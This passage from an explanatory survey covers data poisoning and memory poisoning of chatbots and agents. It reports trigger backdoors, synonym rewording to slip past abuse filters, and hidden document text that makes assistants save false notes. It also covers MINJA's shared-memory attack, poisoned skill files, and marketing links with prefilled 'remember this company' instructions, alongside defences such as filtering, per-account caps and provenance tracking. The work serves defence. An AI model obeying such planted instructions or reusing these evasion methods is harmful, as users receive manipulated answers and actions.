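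When 30% of the training conversations contained abuse and there was no trigger, the BART chatbot gave abusive replies to 22% of polite messages and 61% of abusive ones. BlenderBot's rates were 8% and 40%. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot was more resistant because its developers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. When 1% of conversations contained abuse, polite messages almost never drew an abusive reply, but the BART chatbot's rate on abusive messages still rose from under 1% to as much as 14%. With a trigger and 30% of conversations poisoned, the trigger worked on the BART chatbot in 90% of cases.

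An attacker would struggle to supply 30 per cent of a large service's conversations unnoticed, since that is 300,000 in every million. The study is more useful for what it shows about defences.

### Removing duplicates

An attacker who sends the same sentence thousands of times is easy to stop, because a program can compare the texts and keep only a few copies. Repetition can make an attack much more effective. In the trigger attack on BlenderBot, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time at 30% poisoning when the attackers' abuse often repeated the same phrases, but only 2% of the time when the abuse was more varied.

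Variety does not always weaken an attack, though. The BART chatbot learned the trigger from the varied abuse. Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several wordings of their random-choice request made no significant difference in multiple-choice tests and slightly improved the attack in open answers. Since a language model can paraphrase a sentence many times, removing duplicates mainly stops attackers who don't reword their messages. It also discards honest data, because many people ask the same questions, and how often they ask shows the operator what users need. Limiting the number of copies of a text loses less of this information than keeping only one.

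### Filtering content

Weeks and colleagues tested defences based on classifiers, models that estimate whether a text is abusive. One defence removed abusive examples before training, using either their own classifier or Perspective, a moderation service from Google. Another applied their classifier both to the training examples and to the chatbot's replies. A third kept the abusive examples but labelled them, so that the operator could later ask the chatbot for "clean" replies.

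They then let the attacker adapt by running a program that replaced words in each abusive message with synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged it. The attacker had no access to the operator's own filter. The table gives the share of abusive replies at 30% poisoning, first for an attacker who does not adapt and then for one who does.

| Defence | BART chatbot, abusive messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages | BART chatbot, messages with the trigger |
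|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% / 56.8% | 40.1% / 33.8% | 89.6% / 61.6% |
| Own filter before training | 5.9% / 36.7% | 2.2% / 15.8% | 0.02% / 46.6% |
| Perspective before training | 10.9% / 31.0% | 10.8% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 38.7% |
| Own filter before training and on replies | 5.4% / 18.2% | 1.0% / 13.7% | 0% / 13.4% |
| Labels for clean and abusive examples | 6.6% / 33.5% | 2.1% / 16.4% | 0% / 47.5% |

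Every defence worked well against an attacker who made no effort to hide, but some of these results are probably too favourable because the same classifier filtered the training data and scored the chatbot's replies. Any kind of abuse it failed to recognise could pass the filter and then go uncounted. Once the attacker adapted, the BART chatbot lost most of its protection. Adapting did not always help the attacker, however. In the trigger attack on BlenderBot, only 16.5% of the disguised messages fooled the operator's classifier, and filtering before training kept the attack to about 3%.

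A filter's performance also depends on its settings and on what its developers trained it to find. At the recommended threshold, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the attackers' abuse, so Weeks and colleagues used a lower one. When they trained a classifier on insults alone, the share of abuse it caught fell from 97% to 70% for one chatbot and from 96% to 60% for the other.

Subtler harm is harder to filter. In a follow-up study, *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on data in which 10% of the replies endorsed an abusive remark, expressed a prejudice, or ignored signs that the user was in distress. The resulting chatbot gave harmful replies to 60% of test messages, compared with 13% without the poisoning. Deleting the examples a filter flagged lowered that rate only to between 44% and 53%, depending on the filter. OpenAI's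 moderation service found 37% of the replies that ignored distress, and Perspective found 20%.

Replacing each flagged reply with a stock apology worked better than deleting it, and cut the rate to between 7% and 14%. This is probably because the replacement gives the model a better answer to learn from in the same situation, whereas deletion leaves nothing to counteract the undetected examples. Adding DPO training to make the replacement more probable than the original reply brought the rate below that of the unpoisoned chatbot in nearly every setting, but roughly doubled the training time. Conversation quality suffered little, but the tests covered abusive and insensitive replies. If a filter wrongly flagged a correct answer about a medicine, the replacement would teach the chatbot to avoid the question.

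### Why a polite falsehood gets through

Abuse filters look for features of abusive language, which a false claim may not have. "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level" has the same grammar, tone and subject as the true sentence, so telling them apart requires knowing the boiling point of water. The invented facts and insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiments can pass an abuse filter for the same reason. Ratings don't solve this problem, because an upvote on a false answer looks the same as an upvote on a true one.

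An operator could use another model to check facts in conversations before training on them. This should work for common facts, such as the boiling point of water. It is less likely to work for claims about a small company or a rare drug, where the second model may be no more accurate than the chatbot. The check could also reject new information that users report honestly.

Searching for unusual text doesn't solve the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines an attack that poisons data from many contributors to make a model reveal proprietary information. The paper reports tests of three text anomaly detectors and of a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, which were ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs with nothing harmful in them.

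Preference data is similarly hard to screen. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) covers attacks on text-to-image systems, so its results may not carry over to chatbots. Some of the statistical detectors it tested performed worse than chance, flagging a smaller share of the poisoned comparisons than of the clean ones. An operator who deleted everything such a detector flagged would increase the attacker's share of the data. The paper also points out that most robust training methods are designed for random errors. They can reduce a poisoned rating's effect, but the model still learns which of the two results the attacker preferred.

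Honest ratings are inconsistent too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* attributes this to difficult comparisons, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between raters. A filter that removes every rating that differs from the majority will also remove sincere minority opinions, and it may miss attacks on obscure subjects, where there may be no majority to compare against.

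One alternative is to examine how a reward model uses the ratings. *SAFER* (2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It aims to find comparisons that affect safety-related components in a suspicious way, then correct or remove them. Other recent methods, such as COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, use rules of thumb or compare the judgements of several models. *SAFER* also cites an earlier attack that flipped only 0.3% of preference labels and got past conventional defences, which is a reason to test any such filter against deliberate evasion as well as accidental errors.

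### What an accurate detector would still get wrong

Poisoned conversations are likely to be rare, which limits what even a good detector can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 250 of 1,000,000 conversations are poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The detector finds about 238 poisoned conversations and misses about 12. It also flags about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged conversation in 43 is poisoned.

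Whether this is acceptable depends on what the operator does next. Discarding everything flagged removes 1% of the data, which a large service can probably do without. But the discarded conversations may be mostly about a few subjects, such as medicine or computer security, where honest conversations resemble harmful ones. Having people read all the flagged conversations would take over 340 hours at two minutes each. Closing the accounts behind them would be indefensible, since nearly all of those users did nothing wrong.

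The 12 missed conversations are far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments. But the 95% detection rate assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the filter. If the detector caught only 17.3%, as Perspective did at its recommended setting, 207 poisoned conversations would remain. An attacker could also send more conversations without changing their wording. At a 5% miss rate, sending 5,000 would get 250 past the detector.

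### Judging users as well as messages

A user's repeated false labels may provide more evidence than a single message. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). Their simulated users supplied messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and the labels trained a classifier. Half the users were "helpers" who labelled everything correctly. The others were "trolls" who, in the main test, gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

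To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for every part. Their example-level method removed each example on which the model and the user disagreed. Their user-level method removed all the data from anyone whose labels disagreed with the model too often. They also combined the two, removing the worst users' data first and then the suspicious examples from everyone else.

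A gentler version gives every example *x* a score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g

Here *f(x)* is the probability the model gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model is undecided about a message, so *f* is 0.5. The score is 0.7 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.35 if they average 0.2. The operator removes examples whose scores fall below a threshold, so it may keep a message from one user and remove the same message from another.

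The table gives the error rates of the final classifier. The last column covers trolls who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled all of them safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Trolls who usually give the wrong label | Trolls who label subtle unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
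| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the bad data, using the true labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious examples worked best against the ordinary trolls. It removed 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. Removing only suspicious users worked less well, partly because even the trolls labelled some messages correctly. When all the users were helpers, most methods made the classifier slightly worse.

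The last column is the most worrying for an operator, because no method there did better than training on everything, and some did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of those difficult messages. The model used for checking had learned from the trolls, so its judgements could match theirs and differ from the helpers'. Someone who plants a polite falsehood about an obscure subject has the same advantage.

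Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified the poor ones better than scoring each message alone. The test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations and did not look for false ratings.

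Real attackers can also be more careful than simulated trolls. An account with 95 honest ratings and five poisoned ones still has a good average. Operators should therefore check each account's reliability by subject as well as overall, although few users will have rated any one subject often enough for a dependable estimate.

### Capping what each account contributes

A cap on the number of examples accepted from each account can limit poisoning even if the operator fails to recognise false claims. If the cap is five, an attacker who needs 250 examples in the training data needs at least 50 accounts.

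The order of the steps greatly affects how many accounts an attacker needs. If the operator applies the cap before the detector that misses 5% of poisoned examples, the attacker must submit 5,000 examples from 1,000 accounts. If the detector comes first and the cap counts only the examples that pass it, 50 accounts are enough, because each can keep submitting until five examples get through. Random selection likewise raises the number of accounts needed only if it comes after the cap.

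A per-account cap does not stop attackers who can buy, steal or automatically create accounts, and it does little about a large group of sincere users who reward bad answers. Weeks and colleagues left accounts out of their study, so they did not estimate how much harder a cap would have made their attack. Operators can make extra accounts more expensive by requiring a verified phone number, or by counting accounts that share a payment card as one.

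The cap excludes the most data from the most active users, who may include the experts whose corrections are most useful. A programmer with 200 useful conversations would contribute only five. The operator could raise the cap for accounts with a long and reliable history, but that also gives attackers a reason to build up such accounts in advance. The operator should estimate reliability from everything an account has submitted, since five examples are too few to judge it.

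### Holding data back, and what mathematics can guarantee

Holding new data back for a few weeks before training makes it easier to judge. During that time, other users may report an account, the operator may close it for fraud, or a sudden rush of ratings on one subject may stand out against later activity. The delay also slows an attacker who wants to see how one batch changed the model before preparing the next. It does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait, and it leaves the model out of date. It would be impractical for Cursor's method, because each training step needs fresh data from the current model.

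In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can see the model's weights after every update and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. They calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the damage any such attacker can do.

The model's weights θ change with each new example *z* according to a known rule. With a fixed probability ε the attacker chooses the example, within set limits, and otherwise it comes from honest data. The damage is the long-run average of a loss ℓ(θ), for instance the model's prediction error. For any function λ of the weights, the certificate is

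C = the largest possible value of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

over all weights θ and all examples the attacker may choose, where θ′ is the weights after the next update and E is the average over the chance that the example is honest or poisoned.

C limits the average damage because, by definition, the loss at each step is at most C plus the expected decrease in λ. Each decrease starts from the value where the previous one ended, so over many steps they add up to the difference between the first and last values of λ. Divided by the number of steps, this difference shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded, so the long-run average loss cannot exceed C. Different choices of λ give different limits, and Bose and colleagues look for one that gives a low limit.

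An operator can then choose training settings, such as the size of each update, that keep the limit low without harming normal performance too much. Bose and colleagues tested this on simple image classification with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit.

They also applied it to a very simple reward model trained on ratings of chatbot replies for helpfulness and correctness. An existing language model, BERT, turned each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, and the reward model multiplied these by its own weights and added the results. A commercial chatbot's reward model may have billions of adjustable weights, combined in more complex ways than a simple sum, and its scores then train another model. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

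Even where the guarantee applies, the operator must know or assume ε, the attacker's share of the data. An attacker who floods the service breaks that assumption, though strict caps on accounts make it more realistic. The guarantee also limits only the long-run average of the loss the operator chose, so it allows an occasional bad model. A model can have a low average error across all subjects and still contain a backdoor that appears in one conversation in a million.

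### Testing the candidate before release

As a last check, the operator can compare the newly trained model with the current one before any user sees it. This uses up no training data, but it takes time and computing power, and a false alarm delays the release of a harmless model.

General tests will catch a model that has become rude or incompetent, but they are poor at finding a backdoor. In Weeks and colleagues' experiment with repetitive abuse, BlenderBot was abusive in 99.5% of its replies to messages with the trigger and 0.6% of its replies to other messages. The trigger attacks caused no significant drop in automated scores for conversation quality. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have approved the model.

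The record of origin can help testers decide what to ask. If 200 ratings from new accounts concern one brand of kettle, testers can ask the current model and the candidate about that kettle, using both open and multiple-choice questions, and compare their answers. If the answers have changed, testers can also train another copy without those ratings to see whether the change disappears. If it does, the operator can discard the candidate and keep the current model in service, which is much easier than removing the ratings' influence after release.

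## How false entries get into an assistant's memory

A false note in persistent memory bypasses all the screening that comes before training. It does harm only if the assistant writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it there. For example, if an assistant saves the note "water boils at 90 °C at sea level", its answer to a later cooking question will still be correct if it doesn't retrieve the note, or if it retrieves the note but answers 100 °C.

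### Three stages and three rates

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this cycle with three functions. When an assistant with memory M processes an input U, a writing function W may add entries:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session with a new input U′, a retrieval function R selects entries, and the model G produces its answer *y* from the input and those entries:

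y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The writer W can be the chatbot itself, using a tool for saving notes, or a separate memory manager that follows the conversation and decides what to keep. The retriever R can put every note in the context, have another model choose the relevant ones, or rank the notes by their similarity to the question. To rank them, a program turns each text into a list of numbers *e*, called an embedding, and compares the note *m* with the question *q*:

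similarity(m, q) = e(m) · e(q) / (‖e(m)‖ ‖e(q)‖)

The system then retrieves only the few notes with the highest scores, whether planted or genuine. An attacker can make a planted note more likely to be retrieved by wording it like the questions the user will probably ask.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately, using documents with hidden instructions to save a false note about the user. On GPT-5.5, when the aim was to change the assistant's answers, the document got the note into memory in 99.8% of tests. When the user later raised a related subject, a memory manager retrieved the note 92% of the time. Once the note was in the context, the model followed it in 54% of conversations. The chance of all three is

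0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

so a write rate of almost 100% means that the attack works about half the time. If the user raised an unrelated subject, the retrieval rate was 6% and the model never followed the note, which makes the product zero.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate covers only cases that passed the previous stage. Other studies define their rates differently, often under the same name. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines "attack success rate" as the share of attempts that get a harmful instruction into memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the share of later questions where the agent follows the attacker's reasoning. That figure already accounts for failed writes, so multiplying it by the write rate would count those failures twice.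 *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for success in the session where the agent first reads the malicious text, before memory plays any part. Even Pulipaka and colleagues once call a range of 60% to 89% a retrieval rate, when it is the share of retrieved notes that the models acted on.

### What makes an assistant save a note

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to its memory:

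- Explicit instruction. A text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it.
- Standing policy. The operator's instructions ask the model to save anything relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- Compaction. When a conversation ends or grows too long, the model summarises it and the system keeps the summary.
- Learned procedure. After finishing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a skill, a set of instructions that it will reuse on similar tasks.

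Only the first channel needs text that looks like a command. A wrong boiling point on a cooking page could enter memory through the standing policy or the summary.

The channel also does not identify who supplied the text. It may be the user, someone with brief access to the user's account, or the author of a page, email or file that the assistant reads. It may also be whoever created a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Where several people share a memory store, it may be another user.

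Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a test with 3,240 cases in which an outsider hides an attack in material that an agent reads during a task. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task they inspected the agent's memory, then made a related request in a new session to see whether the agent followed the planted instruction. The table gives the write rate, the share of written entries that the agent later followed, and the product of the two.

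| Attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18% × 44% ≈ 8% | 43% × 86% ≈ 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply of agreement | 68% × 14% ≈ 9% | 76% × 93% ≈ 70% |
| Claim repeated often enough to enter the summary | 45% × 11% ≈ 5% | 85% × 70% ≈ 59% |
| Harmful rule presented as an ordinary fact | 8% × 6% ≈ 0.5% | 65% × 42% ≈ 27% |
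| False record of a successful past task | 32% × 12% ≈ 4% | 73% × 35% ≈ 26% |
| Harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | OpenClaw has no such channel | 58% × 62% ≈ 36% |

On OpenClaw, the delayed command entered memory almost four times as often as the direct one, but the overall results were nearly the same. Both systems ran on the same model, so the large gap between them comes from their design. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw uses its memory only when the model runs a search. These features make HERMES better at remembering its user but also easier to poison.

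These rates may not apply to other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the test supplied the malicious text in a block labelled as external data, along with an instruction to the agent not to trust it. An agent that fetched the same text itself might respond differently.

Dash and colleagues also tried four existing defences against prompt injection, and none gave reliable protection. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68% of the attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks that contained a recognisable command, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or tasks. DataFilter flagged 23% of the attacks and 53% of the harmless inputs.

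Dash and colleagues attribute this weakness to the nature of the attacks, because a planted fact contains no suspicious instruction to detect. Their results only partly support this explanation. Retraining a detector called PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of the less obvious ones from 18% to 47%, so some of the weakness came from its training. But it still missed more than half of them, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5%.

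### A false claim attached to a personal remark

The simplest way to plant a false entry is to type it into the chat. Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, considered an attacker who briefly uses someone else's chatbot, such as an assistant shared by a household or an office. They tested BlenderBot 2, an early chatbot with long-term memory and 2.7 billion weights.

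BlenderBot 2 used a separate model to either summarise each message as a note or save nothing. Its developers had trained that model on conversations about people's lives and tastes, so it seldom saved statements about the world. It made a note for only 5% of 7,178 statements about COVID-19, some true and some false. When Atkins and colleagues put a remark about a favourite ice cream in front of each statement, it made a note for 93%.

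They then paired each of 15 false claims with each of 10 personal remarks. The false claim appeared in the notes in 114 of the 150 cases, or 76%. The wording of the claim mattered more than the remark. Six of the claims appeared every time, while one of three similar claims denying climate change never did.

To test recall, the researchers sent each of the 114 successful messages five times. BlenderBot 2 retrieved five notes at a time, so the copies could fill all five places. After a long unrelated conversation, which added 60 to 70 other notes, the researchers asked about the subject of the claim. The chatbot repeated the false claim in 59.4% of its answers, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted it. With web search, the gap narrowed to 50.8% against 20.3%. The recall test used only claims that the chatbot had stored, so the chance that it would both store a planted claim and repeat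 it in an answer was about 45% without web search (76% × 59.4%).

The memory-only chatbot repeated the planted claim 4% of the time when asked directly whether Area 51, an American military base, contained aliens, but 84% of the time when asked what people know about Area 51. An open question leaves the model to fill in the details, and it can take them from memory. Hillel and colleagues found the reverse for invented facts planted through ratings, so a tester who asks only one kind of question could miss one of the two attacks.

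BlenderBot 2 is far weaker than today's assistants, and its figures are mainly of historical interest. But iTnews' *Australian researchers plant false memories in chatbots* reports that Atkins's informal tests showed the memory of its successor, BlenderBot 3, could still be poisoned.

### Documents that plant notes for later

Pulipaka and colleagues describe an attack in which a document causes an assistant to save a false note in its memory. They call it sleeper memory poisoning because the note can go unused until a relevant subject comes up. For example, a marketing page might make the assistant record that its user prefers a certain brand. The page's author doesn't need access to the memory store or any involvement in the later conversation in which the assistant recommends a product.

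Pulipaka and colleagues used one language model to propose wordings for the hidden text and another to explain why the failed ones had not worked. This produced a template that an attacker could reuse with different documents and false notes. They tested it on 700 combinations of a document and a goal. The note was meant to change the assistant's answers in 500 of these and its actions, such as how it handled files or ran commands, in the other 200.

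The table shows the results for changed answers when the user later raised a related subject. In these tests, the chatbot wrote its own notes and a separate memory manager retrieved them.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 66% |
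| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 78% |

Write rates alone overstate how much safer Claude Sonnet 4.6 is than GPT-5.4. Claude wrote notes much less often but acted on a larger share of those it retrieved, so multiplying the two rates gives almost the same result for both models. When the goal was an action, Claude wrote only 6.5% of the notes, while the other models wrote between 67% and 97%. But when someone had already put such a note in its memory and the later task was related, Claude followed it 60% of the time.

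Multiplying the separate rates gives only estimates, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage on all 700 combinations and the later stages on 400 of the goals. Their end-to-end figures for changed answers run from 41% to 74%, close to the range in the table. For actions they run from 3% to 66%, but multiplying the rates gives as much as 79% for GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that the easiest notes to plant were not the ones the models followed most readily.

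The write rate also depends on the system around the model. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the rate fell from 99.8% to 75% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude, again for changed answers. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer planted notes when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini. The attacker's skill also mattered. A simpler attack, which put the instruction in a fake user review, succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 but 79% of the time on DeepSeek.

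Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This confirms that the attack works outside the laboratory, but these are not typical success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

A user may not notice a planted note for a long time. In conversations on unrelated subjects, the memory manager retrieved notes meant to change answers 3% to 8% of the time, and when one was in the context, the models followed it in at most 6% of conversations. Notes about actions were retrieved more often (13% to 18%) and followed more often (6% to 17%).

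### Planting records through a shared memory

When users share a memory store, the attacker can be an ordinary user who only asks questions. Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack targets agents that save each request with the reasoning that led to the answer. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar past requests and uses them as worked examples.

Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to bring up patient B's prescription when asked about patient A's. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a remark that A's records are now filed under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, and the system saves the question and reasoning together. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. The agent retrieves the earlier entries as examples and supplies the missing step itself. Eventually the saved question looks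 entirely normal, but the reasoning stored with it still leads to the wrong patient. Because the system compares new questions with saved ones, the agent is likely to retrieve this entry as an example when another user asks about A.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three kinds of agent, for medical records, online shopping and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the malicious reasoning, and the agents followed it on 76.8% of later questions about the target. The 76.8% average covers a range from 57% on one set of medical records to 98.9% in the shopping test with GPT-4o. Performance on other questions fell by less than two percentage points in the medical and shopping tests, so the agents would have seemed to work normally.

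The memory stores in these tests were almost empty at the start, which helped the attacker. For three pairs of patients in the medical data where the attack was weakest, Dong and colleagues found that it succeeded 68.9% of the time with 25 ordinary questions and 31.1% with 100. Questions about different patients had similar wording there, so the assistant could retrieve harmless records instead of poisoned ones. In the shopping test, the same increase made almost no difference. According to *SMSR*, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested MINJA under more realistic conditions and also found that existing memories weakened the attack.

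According to *MemPoison* (2026), MINJA works less well when the system selects and summarises what it saves, because the summary may leave out part of the malicious reasoning. An attacker can adapt, for example by disguising a trigger as a name, which a summary is more likely to keep.

Most personal assistants keep each user's notes separate. ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" governs training and does not let one user's assistant read another user's notes, although Dong and colleagues suggest that users share memories through it. MINJA is a greater concern for agents that keep one memory store for a whole hospital, company or customer base.

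### What a note does over many later tasks

A single follow-up question cannot show how long a poisoned note stays active, so Yang and colleagues placed one malicious instruction in the result of a tool an agent used, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The benchmark, MemoryDojo, contains 155 such series and works with five memory systems. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on series of 3 to 35 tasks in a single area, such as banking or travel. The last column shows results for malicious text that another model had refined for each memory system.

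| Memory system | Written | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Series with at least one harmful act | The same, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

Four of the five systems stored some form of the instruction almost every time, but differed greatly in what happened next. Mem0, the fifth, stored it less often, possibly because it reduces each session to a few extracted facts. Graphiti stored it but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking series that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti's memory contained the instruction word for word, but its search returned short facts about how things were related, which left out the instruction.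 An operator of such a system would overestimate the danger by inspecting only the store, and could miss the stored instruction by inspecting only a few answers.

The refined attack worked better mainly because the agent acted more often on what it retrieved. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the share of those retrievals that led to the harmful act rose from 24% to 64%.

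A poisoned note can also produce copies of itself. If the agent retrieves the note and follows its instruction, the system may save a record of the session that also contains the instruction. In the refined attack, between 37% and 63% of the tasks that retrieved poisoned content retrieved some that was saved after the original note. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established practice. Because of these copies, deleting the original note may leave the instruction in memory.

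Long use weakens the attack but does not always stop it. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 50 harmless conversations, all five systems retrieved the poison less often than in comparable series without that history. Letta no longer acted on it at all. With Memora, 45% of the series still contained at least one harmful act, although such acts occurred in only about 5% of later tasks. A short test on an empty memory can therefore greatly overstate the risk to an established user, while an average over all tasks can hide how many series included a harmful act.

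### Skills learned from poisoned answers

A learned skill can do more damage than a note about the user, because the agent may apply it to every task of a certain kind. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked SkillOpt, a system that improves an agent by editing a text file of instructions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and the system scores its answers against reference answers. A second model, the analyst, studies the mistakes and proposes edits to the file. The system ranks the edits, applies the best, and keeps the new version only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks.

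The attacker contributes some of the practice tasks and their reference answers, as someone might with a public data set. In the main experiment, 30% of the 400 practice questions contained a code word and had a fixed phrase as the "correct" answer. The validation questions were not poisoned. In all three runs, the skill file gained a rule linking the code word to the phrase. The agent then gave the phrase for all 200 test questions that contained the code word and for none of the 200 that did not. In the one run with a direct comparison, it answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 171 for an agent trained without poisoning.

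The same approach failed on spreadsheets. Koh and colleagues poisoned 25% of 80 practice tasks so that the agent would learn to write a certain text in a certain cell when it saw the code word. None of the three runs kept the exact rule, and the agent never wrote the text in 120 tests. The analyst had seen the code word, the text and the cell, but it was instructed to propose general edits and not to copy specific values or cell addresses, so its edits left out the details that the attack needed.

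When Koh and colleagues changed that instruction, exact rules appeared in all three runs. In two runs, the system discarded the rule because it accepted only a few edits at a time and ranked others higher. The third run had few enough edits to skip the ranking, so the rule survived, and that agent wrote the planted text in 32 of 40 tests with the code word. Nobody had designed the original instruction or the ranking as a defence, and a small change in settings was enough to remove either obstacle. The question and spreadsheet experiments also used different settings, so they do not show that spreadsheet agents are safer in general.

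A backdoor can get into a skill file even if the system accepts only versions that score higher, because it accepts or rejects all the edits in a version together. In a separate test, Koh and colleagues added a backdoor rule that left the validation score unchanged at 0.17. A useful edit raised the score to about 0.37 on its own and to about 0.38 with the backdoor, so the system would have accepted the backdoor along with the useful edit.

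A skill file is much easier to repair than a model's weights. In one of the question-answering runs, deleting the rule stopped all the planted answers, and the agent still answered 174 of 200 ordinary questions correctly. But the operator first has to find the rule, in a file that was between 629 and 1,562 words long in these experiments.

### Links with the request already written

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some websites had buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which link to the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The assistant receives both as the user's own message, so the instruction bypasses defences that apply only to documents and web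 pages.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies (the detailed account gives exactly 50). The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website made the method easy to copy.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The search covered links sent by email, so it can't be used to estimate how many pages and documents contain hidden instructions of the kind that Pulipaka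 and colleagues tested.

Some security practitioners think that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the technique appears mainly in researchers' demonstrations, which gives organisations time to prepare. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals and spies, since Microsoft found only companies promoting themselves. But Kasabji was giving a professional judgement and did not cite a count of incidents. A planted note can also stay unused for weeks and needs no malicious software or stolen password, so few cases may be known partly because they are hard to detect.

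## Guarding and cleaning a memory store

An operator can stop a false note when the assistant saves it, retrieves it, or is about to act on it. No defence that researchers have tested is reliable alone, so an operator needs defences at each stage and a way to remove the notes that get past them.

### Before the assistant saves a note

The most basic control is to store each note's source with its text. Without the source, "water boils at 90 °C at sea level" looks the same whether the user typed it or a cooking site hid it in a page. The software, not the model, should record the source, since a page could contain a fake quote from the user that fools the model.

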